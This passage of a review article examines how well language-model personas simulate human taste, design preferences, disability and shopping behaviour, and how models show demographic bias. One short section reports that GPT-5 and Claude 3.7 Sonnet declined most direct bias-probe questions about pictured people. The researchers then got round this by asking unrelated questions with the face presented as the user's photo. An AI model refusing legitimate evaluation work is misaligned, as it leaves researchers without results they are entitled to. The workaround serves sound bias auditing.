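The four numbers predicted a person's liking for abstract paintings very well, but they contained almost no information about age, sex or stated interest in art. Raters differed mainly in whether they preferred abstract or figurative art, and 28% of LAPIS raters leaned the opposite way from the population. The average preference would predict these people's taste wrongly, and nothing in a demographic persona would identify them. This minority was much smaller among 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same paintings.

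Demographic groups differ somewhat in how they score images. *On the Role of Individual Differences* (2025) reports that score distributions in the PARA and LAPIS datasets hardly differ by gender but differ more clearly by education, though such differences are a poor guide to any one person's scores.

### One judgment instead of a panel

A model could still predict an image's average rating, which is often all a designer wants, but Qwen's raw ratings predicted it poorly. Qwen gave its most common score in 34% to 56% of answers, while the most common human score made up only 5% to 30% of human ratings. Every persona gave the same score on about half of the photographs, an extreme case of flattening.

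Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad then calibrated the model's scores to human ratings on half of the images and tested the calibrated scores on the other half. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | PARA photographs | EVA photographs | LAPIS paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every image | 0.103 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Personas, raw | 0.182 | 0.110 | 0.161 |
| Personas, calibrated | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
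| Persona-free baseline, calibrated | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.079 |

Calibration matters far more than the personas do. On photographs, the model is slightly more accurate without personas, by about 0.02 points on PARA's five-point scale. That difference is too small to matter to a designer, but the number of calls does matter. Without personas, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so one call can replace a panel of 26 to 34 personas.

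The personas did a little better on paintings. However, their prompt also included the hint that some people love abstract art and others only figurative work. The persona-free prompt lacked this hint, which may explain the gain.

A test with pairs of AI-generated images shows that a panel of personas can easily look better than it is. Each persona contained only a voter's country, language or both. The personas' majority vote matched the crowd's on 65.9% of pairs, compared with 60.0% for a rule that always chose the image from the more popular generator. When the researchers compared the personas of half the voters with the votes of the other half, the personas' lead over the rule shrank to 0.4 percentage points (61.9% against 61.5%).

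### Group gaps before and after centring

To test predictions of group gaps, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad again split the raters of each image in two and compared the gaps predicted for one half with the real gaps in the other. The predictions should carry over only if the model has learned something about the group rather than about particular raters. On LAPIS, agreement on gaps between nationalities fell from 0.12 to 0.02. Agreement on gaps between people with different levels of interest in art held up at 0.23, close to the estimated limit of 0.26 set by noise in the human ratings.

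These figures are uncentred correlations. If p is the predicted gap on an image and q the real one, then

uncentred correlation = Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²)

An ordinary correlation first subtracts the averages of p and q. This one does not, so a model scores well if it knows only that one group rates everything higher. Centring subtracts the average gap between the two groups, and what remains is how the gap varies from image to image. Here is an invented example of how much more highly art enthusiasts rate four paintings than other people do:

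| Painting | Real gap | Predicted gap | Real gap, centred | Predicted gap, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 12 | 5 | +2 | −1 |
| C | 8 | 7 | −2 | +1 |
| D | 8 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The uncentred correlation is 240 / √(148 × 416) = 0.97, but after centring it is 0. The model correctly predicts that enthusiasts give higher ratings, but it doesn't predict which paintings they like most, which is what a gallery choosing prints for them needs to know.

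In the real data, centring reduced the agreement for interest in art from 0.23 to 0.03. This drop is only weak evidence against the model, because the centred gaps of the two human halves didn't agree with each other either. There were too few raters per image to measure any difference in which paintings the groups preferred, and the model had picked up the one difference that was measurable.

Age gives clearer evidence against the model. The two halves of the human raters did agree on which EVA photographs divided the age groups, with an estimated upper limit of 0.31 for the correlation after centring, but no centred correlation in the study exceeded 0.03. Before centring, the correlations between predicted and real gaps on EVA were slightly negative, at −0.03 for age and −0.13 for photographic experience. Real viewers aged 21 to 25 gave the lowest ratings of any age group, and amateurs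 rated lower than both beginners and professionals, whereas the model's ratings rose steadily with age and experience.

These false gaps were small. Across age groups, the model's ratings varied only about a twelfth as much as people's. Enlarging the gaps to match the variation in people's ratings would have made the predictions worse. The prompt told the model to let age and experience shape "how critical or generous" the viewer was, which may have encouraged the error.

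Companies that already have ratings from the groups they care about don't need the model for this task. A table of average gaps, measured on other people and other images, matched or beat the personas on seven of eight tests. But the table needs enough people in each group, and the nationalities for which the model was most wrong, Tunisian and Turkish, had only one rater each.

### Telling a model that the viewer is a woman

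In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of adding only a phrase such as "As a female" to a prompt. They asked 19 multimodal models about the technical quality, appeal and emotional effect of all 31,220 photographs in PARA, and ran a smaller test on LAPIS.

One of Li and colleagues' measures compares how often a model gives each answer for different groups. It is zero when the answers are the same for every group, so it counts any difference as bias. A model that correctly reproduced a real difference between groups would get a worse score than one that ignored the persona. Li and colleagues recognise that some differences are legitimate, so they also measure how similar the model's answers are to those of real raters in each group.

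They conclude that larger models are fairer. On LAPIS, the first measure fell from 0.47 to 0.20 between the 2-billion-parameter and 38-billion-parameter versions of one model, InternVL2.5. But another of their measures, which considers each type of image separately, does not fall steadily. For education, it is 0.51 in the smallest version, 0.14 in a medium-sized one and 0.48 in the largest. A small difference between groups could also mean that the model makes little use of the persona.

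When the prompt did not mention identity, 17 of the 19 models described the emotions in a photograph more as real women did than as real men did. When it named a gender, 17 models matched men better. The figures suggest that the models mainly became worse at matching women, although Li and colleagues interpret the change as a shift towards male preferences. Of the 15 models with before-and-after results, 13 matched women's answers less well once the prompt named a gender, while six matched men's less well. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, similarity to women's answers fell by 0.38, while similarity to men's rose by 0.03.

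For most of these models, the word "female" made predictions about women less accurate than no persona, as one would expect if the word brings in a stereotype. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, predicted fear more often for women, younger people and the less educated. That result compares the model's answers only with one another, so it doesn't prove that this gap is false. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

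### Comments that match the persona when the ratings do not

The simulated viewers in Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's study also explained each rating in a sentence. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess one attribute of the persona, such as interest in art, from the wording of a comment alone. They scored it with AUC, roughly the chance that it ranks a comment from the right group above one from another group. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

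The classifier scored 0.58 on PARA and 0.70 on both EVA and LAPIS, but only about 0.50 on comments written without a persona. Removing every word that appeared in any of the dataset's personas, including all ages and nationalities, hardly changed the scores, so the comments do more than repeat the prompt word for word, though they may still paraphrase it. The removal test shows little on EVA, because only 0.3% of its comments contained such a word.

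On the EVA dataset, the model's comments sounded like a beginner or a professional, but its ratings reversed the real difference between levels of photographic experience. This is probably because a persona shifts the probability of every word the model writes, so the shift has many chances to show in a sentence. A rating is a single number, and this model strongly favoured one or two of them. The answer format also put the rating before the comment, so the comment could justify the rating but not influence it.

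This mismatch is risky because design teams usually read comments more closely than they check ratings. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested a practical use of such comments by having ten personas criticise each of 100 photographs and an image editor act on their complaints. An automatic scorer picked the best of up to 30 edits. On its scale of about 1 to 10, the personas' advice raised scores by 0.170, compared with 0.164 for one fixed request to improve the image and 0.187 for a rotating list of eight generic requests. The personas needed 110 extra model calls per image.

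The advice was also less varied than the personas. Ten personas, six women and four men ranging from beginners to experts in art, looked at an edited photograph of a cat, and all ten advised removing its green eyes to make it look more natural. No human judged any of the edits, so the test shows only that the scorer did not give higher scores to edits that followed the personas' advice.

### How far these results extend

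Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so a newer model might follow personas more accurately. It also gave only its most likely rating, because its default settings overrode Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's request for random sampling. Suppose a persona raises the probability of an 8 from 30% to 45% while a 7 stays at 50%. The model still answers 7, so the rating doesn't show the persona's effect. Some of the flattening therefore comes from always choosing the most likely rating.

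The prompts with and without a persona differed in other ways too. The persona-free prompt asked for the judgment of a typical viewer, which may have helped the model predict averages. All the personas were short texts, so the results do not cover pictures of a person, or personas based on interviews and past behaviour. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad expect their comparisons to carry over to other models, but not the specific numbers.

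### Twenty-nine real design tests

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, tested larger commercial models on everyday design work. They collected 29 preference tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. Together, the tests had 2,073 participants and 78 choices between designs, which included app screens, navigation, illustrations and alternative wordings. GPT-4.1 saw the same material and answered the same questions as the participants.

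In the standard set-up, the model received a description of the whole audience and wrote answers for 20 people at a time. The design these simulated people chose most often matched the participants' favourite in 53% of tasks. Many tasks must have offered more than two designs, since the simulated panels chose 2.6 different ones on average, so 53% is somewhat better than guessing but still a poor basis for choosing a design.

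Kuric and colleagues then changed one thing at a time and counted the tasks in which the split of votes differed significantly from the real one:

| Set-up | Tasks with a significantly different split |
|---|---|
| Standard: GPT-4.1, description of the whole audience | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4.1 | 38% |
| Temperature reduced from 1 to 0.2 | 41% |
| Unlikely words excluded (top-p of 0.2) | 38% |
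| No details about the audience | 46% |
| A separate persona for each participant | 91% |

Removing all details about age, education, personality and experience from the personas made almost no difference, whereas in the concept tests by Maier and colleagues, removing demographics made the ranking of products much worse. But many of the details in this study were not facts about the participants. When a test had no specific target audience, the researchers filled in missing details with statistics for internet users and general populations. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether accurate personas help.

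Giving each participant a separate persona made the splits much worse, because nearly all the personas chose the same design. Kuric and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone makes the same choice and 1 when all options are equally popular. It averaged 0.86 for people, 0.93 for the standard set-up and 0.28 for separate personas. With two designs, these averages correspond to splits of about 72 to 28, 65 to 35 and 95 to 5. A designer would therefore see a fairly close split or a near-unanimous one depending only on how the prompt presented the audience.

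The paper's conclusion that newer models do not help is too strong. GPT-5.2 picked the participants' favourite in 65% of tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-4.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement. OpenAI has also released more capable models since then.

The models' explanations also had problems. Some praised the visibility of buttons that were identical in every option, and others claimed that the design was vaguely familiar from other websites. The explanations also left out the objections a design team most needs to hear. Unlike people, the models never expressed dislike of all the options, and they did not mention personal reluctance, such as not wanting to share the information a screen asked for.

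All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which provides tools for testing designs with real people and so has an interest in finding that simulations fail. They declare no competing interests. The tests are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the results against the designs. A team cannot settle the matter by asking several models either, because agreement between models does not imply agreement with people, as *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* points out (Bux, Rios and colleagues, 2026).

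### Trained designers disagree too

A low score for a model may partly reflect disagreement among people. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile screens. Two designers preferred the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. Since chance agreement is about 50%, they covered only a quarter of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

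(0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

This matches the value Peng and colleagues report for Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement. Designers agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as login pages and media players (54% to 57%).

Thirteen of the designers explained their choices on the most contested pairs. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information at once. They also disagreed about light and dark themes, decorative pictures, and how much a screen's main button should stand out. The persona "professional designer, values clarity" would fit people on both sides of each disagreement.

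Peng and colleagues trained a small model separately on each designer's choices, and it predicted that designer's other choices with 60.2% accuracy. The same model trained on everyone's choices, with 20 times as much data, reached 57.5%. GPT-5 scored 57.7% without examples and 58.9% with examples from the same designer. A person's own choices are evidently more useful than a larger number of other people's, but the gain is small. On average, copying the choice of one randomly picked colleague would have predicted a designer's choice more accurately than any of these models.

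### When a profile does help

*PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Woven by Toyota, provides the most favourable evidence for personas. The researchers trained a multimodal model on people's answers to questions about interfaces and on generated explanations of why each person chose one answer over the others. On website screenshots rated from 1 to 9, the trained model predicted the person's exact rating 43.5% of the time when given the participant's profile and 35.5% when given a generic persona. GPT-5.5 without this training was right 29.5% of the time, and always guessing the most common rating would have been right 24.1% of the time.

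The eight-percentage-point improvement from the profile seems to conflict with the audit, where profiles predicted nothing about new raters. This may be because the trained model can learn which kinds of people like which kinds of pages, while the audit's regressions could only predict whether someone rated generously or harshly. The website profiles may also contain more useful facts.

Another possibility is that the profile identified individual participants. If the training data included other ratings by the same people, the model could have used a detailed profile to link each person to their earlier ratings. The gain would then come from a person's own ratings, which the audit also found useful, and would disappear with new customers.

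On either explanation, most of the accuracy came from the human answers. When Bougie and colleagues kept the profiles but left out the training on explained answers, accuracy fell to 18.7%, worse than always guessing the most common rating.

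## Describing a person in words or showing a picture

Each simulated viewer in these tests of taste was a short written description. A multimodal model can also receive a persona as a photograph, for example when a customer sends a selfie to a styling assistant or a design team adds a stock photo to its persona sheet. A photograph contains details that nobody chose to include and lacks others that could be written in a sentence.

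### One persona in four forms

In *A Thousand Words or An Image*, Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025) compared describing a person in words with showing a picture. They made up 40 people, each defined in one line by age, sex, occupation and city, such as a 35-year-old male chef from Paris. GPT-4o mini expanded the line into a description, an image generator drew a picture from it, and GPT-4o mini then described the picture in a paragraph.

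Five models played each person and answered 60 questions about the person's age, job and city. Half the questions were framed as everyday situations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how consistent the answers were with the persona and, for GPT-4o, how much it adopted a distinctive way of speaking.

| What the model received | GPT-4o, consistency | Pixtral 12B, consistency | Llama 3.2 11B, consistency | GPT-4o, way of speaking |
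|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 3.44 | 2.38 | 2.79 | 2.07 |
| Picture | 3.03 | 2.77 | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| Picture, with the line typed in the prompt | 3.20 | 2.33 | 2.16 | 1.61 |
| Picture, with the line printed under it | 3.91 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 1.59 |

Describing the person in a paragraph produced the most distinctive speech in all five models. Three models were most consistent when the caption was printed on the image, while the two Llama models were most consistent with the paragraph. The same caption had much less effect when it was in the prompt, perhaps because, as Broomfield and colleagues suggest, training teaches models to attend to text inside images. Printing "Anna, 68" on a photo may therefore produce different answers from typing it in the prompt.

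When GPT-4o chose between an answer based on the paragraph and one based on the picture alone, it preferred the one based on the paragraph at least 98% of the time. This probably overstates the difference, because an automatic judge may reward longer answers, and GPT-4o's own answers contained about 186 different words with the paragraph and 137 with the picture. Nine people who graded a small sample gave the paragraph 3.25 on average and the other forms between 2.71 and 2.84.

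A high score also doesn't mean a real Parisian chef would answer this way. When asked for a school reunion playlist, the chef shown as a picture suggested Nirvana and Britney Spears, while the chef described in words suggested OutKast and Usher, which suits a 35-year-old better. Neither printed excerpt contains a French song. Broomfield and colleagues asked no questions about sex, because judging the answers would have required relying on stereotypes.

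All five models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison on their successors. *Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) offers related evidence from newer models, but only for written personas. The models predicted where a person would look on a web page. The predicted share of viewing time on the sports section differed between a persona passionate about sports and one averse to sports by 8 percentage points in a model with 4 billion parameters, 19 in one with 9 billion and 30 in one with 32 billion.

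So larger models seem to follow a written persona more strongly. Having the smallest model first write a note about what the person would look at added another 29 points. But the notes also made the predicted gaze depend on irrelevant facts, such as an interest in knitting. No public eye-tracking data describe viewers by persona, so Shin could not check which of these differences are realistic.

### What comes with a photograph

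A customer can tell a shopping assistant that she hikes and needs a jacket without mentioning her race or weight. If she sends a photograph instead, she can't choose which of her apparent race, age, sex, body shape, clothes and surroundings to reveal. For age alone, *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) lists facial features, hairstyle, clothing and gestures as possible cues. But the photograph doesn't show what would probably help most, such as which jackets she has bought before.

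Temporary details in a picture, such as a smile or the lighting, can also affect what a model associates with a person. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) varied one feature at a time in artificial faces and measured how strongly CLIP associated each face with words such as "friendly". Smiling changed the associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. If young people smile more in photographs, researchers using ordinary photos could mistake the effect of smiling for an effect of age.

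In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested more of the features that matter to a fashion retailer. They generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, with a single change such as glasses or a business suit. They then asked six open models to choose between pairs of words such as "wealthy" and "poor". The models' judgments differed about twice as much by age and body type as by ethnicity or gender. The changes in appearance most affected whether the models called someone stylish or wealthy.

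Clothing had the strongest effect of any feature, but part of that effect may be due to framing, because the clothing pictures showed the whole body and the original pictures showed only the head and shoulders. A model that reads worn-out clothes as a sign of poverty might suggest only cheap products. Kolli and colleagues did not test this, but the simulated shoppers described earlier became far more sensitive to price when their prompt mentioned a tight budget.

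A model can respond differently to a picture of a person than to a description in words, even when both convey the same identity. *VIGNETTE* (2025) compares which people Llama 3.2 chose with and without images of them. The model chose British, European and Hispanic people more often with images, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often with text alone.

### Pictures that differ only in race or sex

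To separate the effect of race or sex from everything else in a photograph, researchers use sets of images that differ in the person's race or sex but are otherwise as similar as possible. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to create four versions of each of 50 scenes, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. The scenes were ambiguous, so a person in hospital scrubs, for instance, could be a doctor or a nurse.

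All four models tested, which date from 2023, linked male-dominated jobs more with men than with women, and tended to call the man in scrubs a doctor and the woman a nurse. The models showed no significant difference by race when asked directly whether someone was, say, a burglar or a home-owner, but open-ended questions about the same pictures did reveal differences. All four linked a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit with crime, while none did so for the white woman. An audit that uses only multiple-choice questions can therefore miss stereotypes that appear in free text, the form in which a shopping assistant gives most of its advice.

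Newer models often decline such questions. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* that, in a sample of Fraser and Kiritchenko's prompts, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 52% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81%. They therefore stopped asking about the person in the picture. Instead, they presented a face as the user's own photo and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person, and no model refused. The faces came from different real people, with race and age balanced between men and women.

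Mechanics appeared more often in stories for men and nurses in stories for women, though the user's face should not affect the character's job. On a scale from 0 (no difference between male and female users) to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5, GPT-4o 26.3 and the worst of the 20 models 48.0. Some of each score may be due to chance, since a job that appears in only a few stories will rarely split evenly between men and women.

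Hirota and colleagues also report that a photograph produces more bias than a sentence such as "I'm a woman" (27.3 versus 21.4). But they gave the sentence to a text-only model and the photograph to a related multimodal model, so the difference may come from the models. Giving both to the same multimodal model would be a better test.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, controlled the pictures more tightly. They started with 48 photographs of people at work and made ten versions of each, one male and one female for each of five races, changing only the face and leaving the clothes, pose and background the same. They then showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, was better educated, or would feel safer to approach.

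The models favoured men on income and women on safety. On income, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always made the same choice in 79% of the pairings between groups, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. The models often chose White men over other groups, and other groups over Black women. As in the worked example, a forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a near-certain result, so these figures don't mean that the models associate the groups with hugely different incomes.

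Chen and colleagues also compared their results on edited photographs with results on an earlier set of ordinary photographs. Gemini's salary estimates differed by sex about twice as much on the ordinary photographs. The two sets show different people and scenes, but the result suggests that clothing and background add to the effect of the face.

### What these tests can say about products

No published study appears to have shown a model photographs of different people and measured how its product, gift or style suggestions change. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) examines product lists for named groups, but its prompts contain no photographs. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compares the cars, backpacks and cups that image generators draw when the prompt names a group and when it does not.

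The existing tests show that models use a face even when the task gives them no reason to, so a shopping assistant that receives a selfie probably does the same. The tests cannot show how much its suggestions would change, or whether a change would be a mistake. The score that Hirota and colleagues use and the measure that Li and colleagues applied to photograph ratings both count any difference between groups as bias, even though men and women do buy different clothes.

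A product test therefore needs human data as well as matched pictures. Researchers could attach each of the ten versions of Chen and colleagues' photographs to a request for a gift idea, then compare how the suggestions differ between groups with how people in those groups differ in what they say they want. The same request without a photograph would provide the baseline.

### Telling a model about poor eyesight, and showing it

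Disability makes the difference between words and pictures especially clear. A designer might tell a model that it has low vision and ask whether it can read the label on a bottle. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) of Netflix tested whether models given such personas answer like the people described, mainly using Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For each task, Chen also made a simple prediction using only the facts in the persona, which a useful simulation should at least match.

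In the reading test, the personas described 56 real people with low vision by their diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and the smallest letters they could identify on an eye chart. The models had to estimate the smallest print at which each person could read sentences. The simple rule of using the smallest letter size as the answer was off by about one and a half lines of an eye chart on average. None of the three models did better, because they mostly copied the letter size too.

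Copying fails for people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina and can make sentences much harder to read than single letters. The persona named the disease, but the models still read smaller print than these people can. A regression on the same three facts predicted who would read worse than their letter size suggested, with a correlation of 0.38. No model's correlation exceeded 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero in this sample.

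In the colour blindness test, the models put coloured caps in order of hue. Textbooks describe the typical order for each type of colour blindness, and following these descriptions would have given 60 correct results out of 60. With a persona, Claude Opus 5.5 got 44 right, Gemini 37 and GPT-6 Sol 13. Claude and Gemini usually gave red-blind personas the order typical of green-blind people. When Chen left out the persona and instead changed the colours in the picture to match what people with each type see, the models got between 54 and 59 right.

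In the subtitle test, all 19 deaf or hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English viewers. The models chose two lines for every persona, which erased this gap of 48 percentage points, and they made the same choice without a persona. A company that compared the models' answers only with those of the deaf or hard-of-hearing viewers would have found perfect agreement and might have credited the persona for it.

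Viewers also differed in where they liked subtitle lines to break, but their personas varied 8 to 20 times less or not at all. A model shown ten of a viewer's own choices predicted the rest better than it did without them, but only about as well as a simple predictor given the same ten. Adding the persona to those examples made no difference.

Chen's test of blur explains part of the failure. Four people with normal sight named objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. Fourteen models received either the same blurred photographs or clear ones with a persona that stated the equivalent eyesight. The persona had no effect on recognition in any model. At the strongest blur, people could only guess, while models with the equivalent persona still named 84% to 98% of the objects. Blurring the photographs lowered accuracy in every model, and in seven of them by about as much as in people.

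A persona adds words to the model's input but does not remove the numbers that represent the picture. Chen examined the internal states of three open models and could identify the object from them as easily with the blur persona as without it. The test was limited because it used very few human observers, showed each photograph for only a fifth of a second, used short personas, and relied on artificial blur, which is not the same as an eye disease.

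### Estimating a group's answers or answering as a member

When Chen asked the models to estimate how accurately people with a given level of eyesight would name the objects, the three main models predicted between 80% and 98% of the accuracy that people actually lose to blur. This kind of question has the model describe a group from outside, while a persona prompt has it answer as one member. Chen's results show that a model can predict a group's answers and still not give those answers when it is prompted with a persona.

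Visual illusions produced the same split. The models' own answers showed 1% to 20% of the human error, while their estimates of how many adults each picture would fool showed 65% to 85%. A persona can sometimes bring that knowledge into the model's own answers. Describing a young adult raised Gemini's illusion effect from 20% to 84% of the human one. But age personas did not reproduce the measured differences between age groups, so a human-like error is not evidence that the model has captured how older people differ.

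A manufacturer testing a medicine label for older customers could ask the model about those customers instead of asking it to play one. The persona "You are 80 and have cataracts" may well produce complaints about small print because people expect an 80-year-old to make them, even though the model reads every word of the label. Asking what percentage of 80-year-olds with cataracts could read the label draws more directly on the model's knowledge. Similarly, a retailer can ask what share of women over 65 would choose a particular kettle, instead of having 200 personas choose one. Chen cites a finding that language models are better at describing a group's opinions than at answering as its members.

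An estimate is still no substitute for a survey. It gives one figure for the group and does not show how its members differ. It can also be badly wrong without warning. Gemini and GPT-6 Sol predicted almost no effect for an illusion that strongly misleads people, and Claude and Gemini predicted an effect four to five times too large for a weak one. A model could also present a stereotype about older shoppers as a precise percentage.

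Changing the picture is a better first check when the question is what people can see. Recolouring a package design can reveal two colours that some customers will confuse, and blurring a label shows roughly how legible it is. This method can still fail for individuals. When Chen filtered the reading test to match each person's eyesight, the results were close to the group's average for most models, but the errors for individual readers were one to two chart lines larger than those of the simple rule. The filter could not represent damage to the centre of the retina.

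Data from disabled people can also be used to train the tool that judges a design. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) studied the navigation preferences of blind and low-vision participants, used them to simulate a larger set of ratings, and trained an automatic judge on those ratings. The judge matched human ratings better than existing model judges did. A company could train a similar judge for packaging or appliances, but it would first have to ask disabled customers what they need.

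## Personas built from records of a person's own behaviour

Besides a customer's age and city, a shop usually has records of her searches, page views and purchases. A persona built from these records should make a model less likely to rely on stereotypes about what people of her age or sex like.

### From a purchase log to a persona

*PAARS* (Mansour, Perelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Amazon builds personas from customers' shopping records. The team gives the model Claude 3 Sonnet six months of a customer's searches, views and purchases, followed by a list of older purchases. In response to one prompt, the model writes a profile covering gender, age, relationships, education, industry, salary, home ownership, children and interests, with a reason for each entry. In response to a second, it describes how the customer weighs things like price, quality, reviews and brand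 reputation. The finished persona contains both answers, the model's reasoning and the record itself.

Shi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Bought*, compress the record much further. They write out a customer's purchases as text and have a language model choose labels from a fixed list, such as Busy Parents or Bargain Hunters. Relabelling ten million customers every month with GPT-4 would cost about $2.4 million a year, so the model labels only about 5% of customers, and the rest get the labels of people who bought similar things. Adding the labels to an existing recommender improved its accuracy by up to 12%.

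A label can add assumptions that go beyond the recorded behaviour. Shi and colleagues suggest that a Health Enthusiast favours kiwis for their vitamins and avoids bananas because of their calories. This is a stereotype about a group defined by behaviour, and many people who buy vitamins and running shoes also eat bananas.

A purchase record can include product images as well as text. The prompts in *ReasonRec* (2026) list each past purchase with its photograph and ask what the customer will buy next, and *PixRec* (2026) trains a multimodal model on similar sequences. In *VLM4Rec* (2026), however, matching products by text gave the best recommendations and matching by image the worst, with two ways of combining them in between. For a customer who has bought a wool coat, a knitted hat and leather gloves, image matching may find similar-looking fabrics regardless of whether they are warm enough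 for winter.

### Does the model stick to the persona?

A persona only helps if the model acts on it. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using 360 personas and 468 products with pictures, in five categories: women's clothing, men's clothing, laptops, smartwatches and games. A model playing the customer chats with a sales agent, which is also a model, and either buys something or leaves.

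Each persona comes with preferences, dealbreakers and a list of acceptable products. Crystal, for example, is 82, volunteers at a library and wants machine-washable jeans for under $50. Four pairs in the shop qualify. A simulated customer makes the right decision by buying a recommended product from the acceptable list, or by leaving if the agent has recommended nothing on it. GPT-5.6 did so in 73% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72%. The models often accepted products that had a dealbreaker. The sales agent's tone could also lead them to buy an unsuitable product or reject a suitable one.

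The researchers then trained Gemma 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in two stages. The first used simulated conversations about women's clothing, rewritten to resemble real shoppers' dialogue, and the second rewarded the model mainly for decisions that fitted the persona. The reported score rises from 42% to 65%, but only the first figure includes women's clothing, where the untrained model scored 81%. On the other four categories, the average rose from 34% to about 62% after the first stage and 65% after the second, so the rewards added little. Prompting the untrained model to talk more like a human cut its overall score to 25%.

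None of these scores measures whether a model's choice matches a real shopper's. The personas are based on Nemotron-Personas, a set of invented people matched to US population statistics, and the researchers generated preferences to suit each one's background and age. They used real dialogues only as a guide to how shoppers talk. So if a persona contains a stereotype about 82-year-olds, a model scores higher by following it.

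The stock also builds in an assumption about sex. Clothes are either "female" or "male", and each category has its own set of personas, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would wrongly steer a woman away from men's jeans.

### Predicting what a real shopper does

PAARS does compare the model with real customers. In 4,600 trials, it had to pick which of four products a customer had bought:

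| What the model received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the customer | 25.5% |
| Inferred profile | 36.0% |
| Inferred shopping preferences | 39.0% |
| Shopping record | 41.1% |
| All of these | 47.3% |

The record was more useful than the profile the model had guessed from it, and the two kinds of guesses together added another six points. The profile also lists the customer's interests, and Mansour and colleagues chose the three wrong products from outside those interests, so the list is a strong hint. The gain therefore doesn't show that the guesses about age, sex or income were right. Nor is 47% high when the wrong answers are so unlike the customer's taste. A simple rule, such as picking the product most similar to past purchases, would have been a useful baseline. In the simulated supermarket, a household's own purchase rates predicted its baskets slightly better than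 a language model given those rates.

Personas reduced flattening. On a scale of how varied the viewed products were, simulated shoppers scored 0.04 without personas and 0.66 with them, while real shoppers scored 0.97.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *OPeRA*. They recorded 692 Amazon sessions by 51 people who shopped as usual for four weeks with a browser plug-in installed. The participants also answered questions about their demographics, shopping habits and personality. A model received these answers as a persona, along with the session so far, and had to predict the exact next action, including which button the shopper clicked or what words they typed.

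GPT-4.1 was right 21.5% of the time with the persona and 22.1% without it, and the persona didn't raise the accuracy of the three other models either. It made GPT-4.1 slightly better at predicting the type of action but worse at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. The test sessions came from only 15 people, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, knowing that someone is a sociable bargain hunter probably doesn't help much in predicting whether she will read a review or look at another colour.

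Training on real sessions helped much more. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 customers. The best model without this training, DeepSeek-R1, correctly predicted 11.9% of actions. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 17.3% after training. On the OPeRA data, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 4.1% to 35.1%.

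The task included no description of the shopper, so this gain comes mostly from learning how people in general shop online. Only 14% of the real sessions ended in a purchase, and people often revised their searches, for instance from "disney gift" to "disney gift card". Untrained models bought too often and rarely revised a search.

In both studies the models worked from the code of the web pages. Wang and colleagues saved screenshots but did not use them in their experiments, so neither study shows how much product pictures would help.

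### Interviews and long surveys

Some researchers ask people about themselves at length instead of recording what they do. They put the answers into a prompt to create a "digital twin", a model that answers new questions as that person.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games in which they divided real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each participant and answers questions that the participant has also answered.

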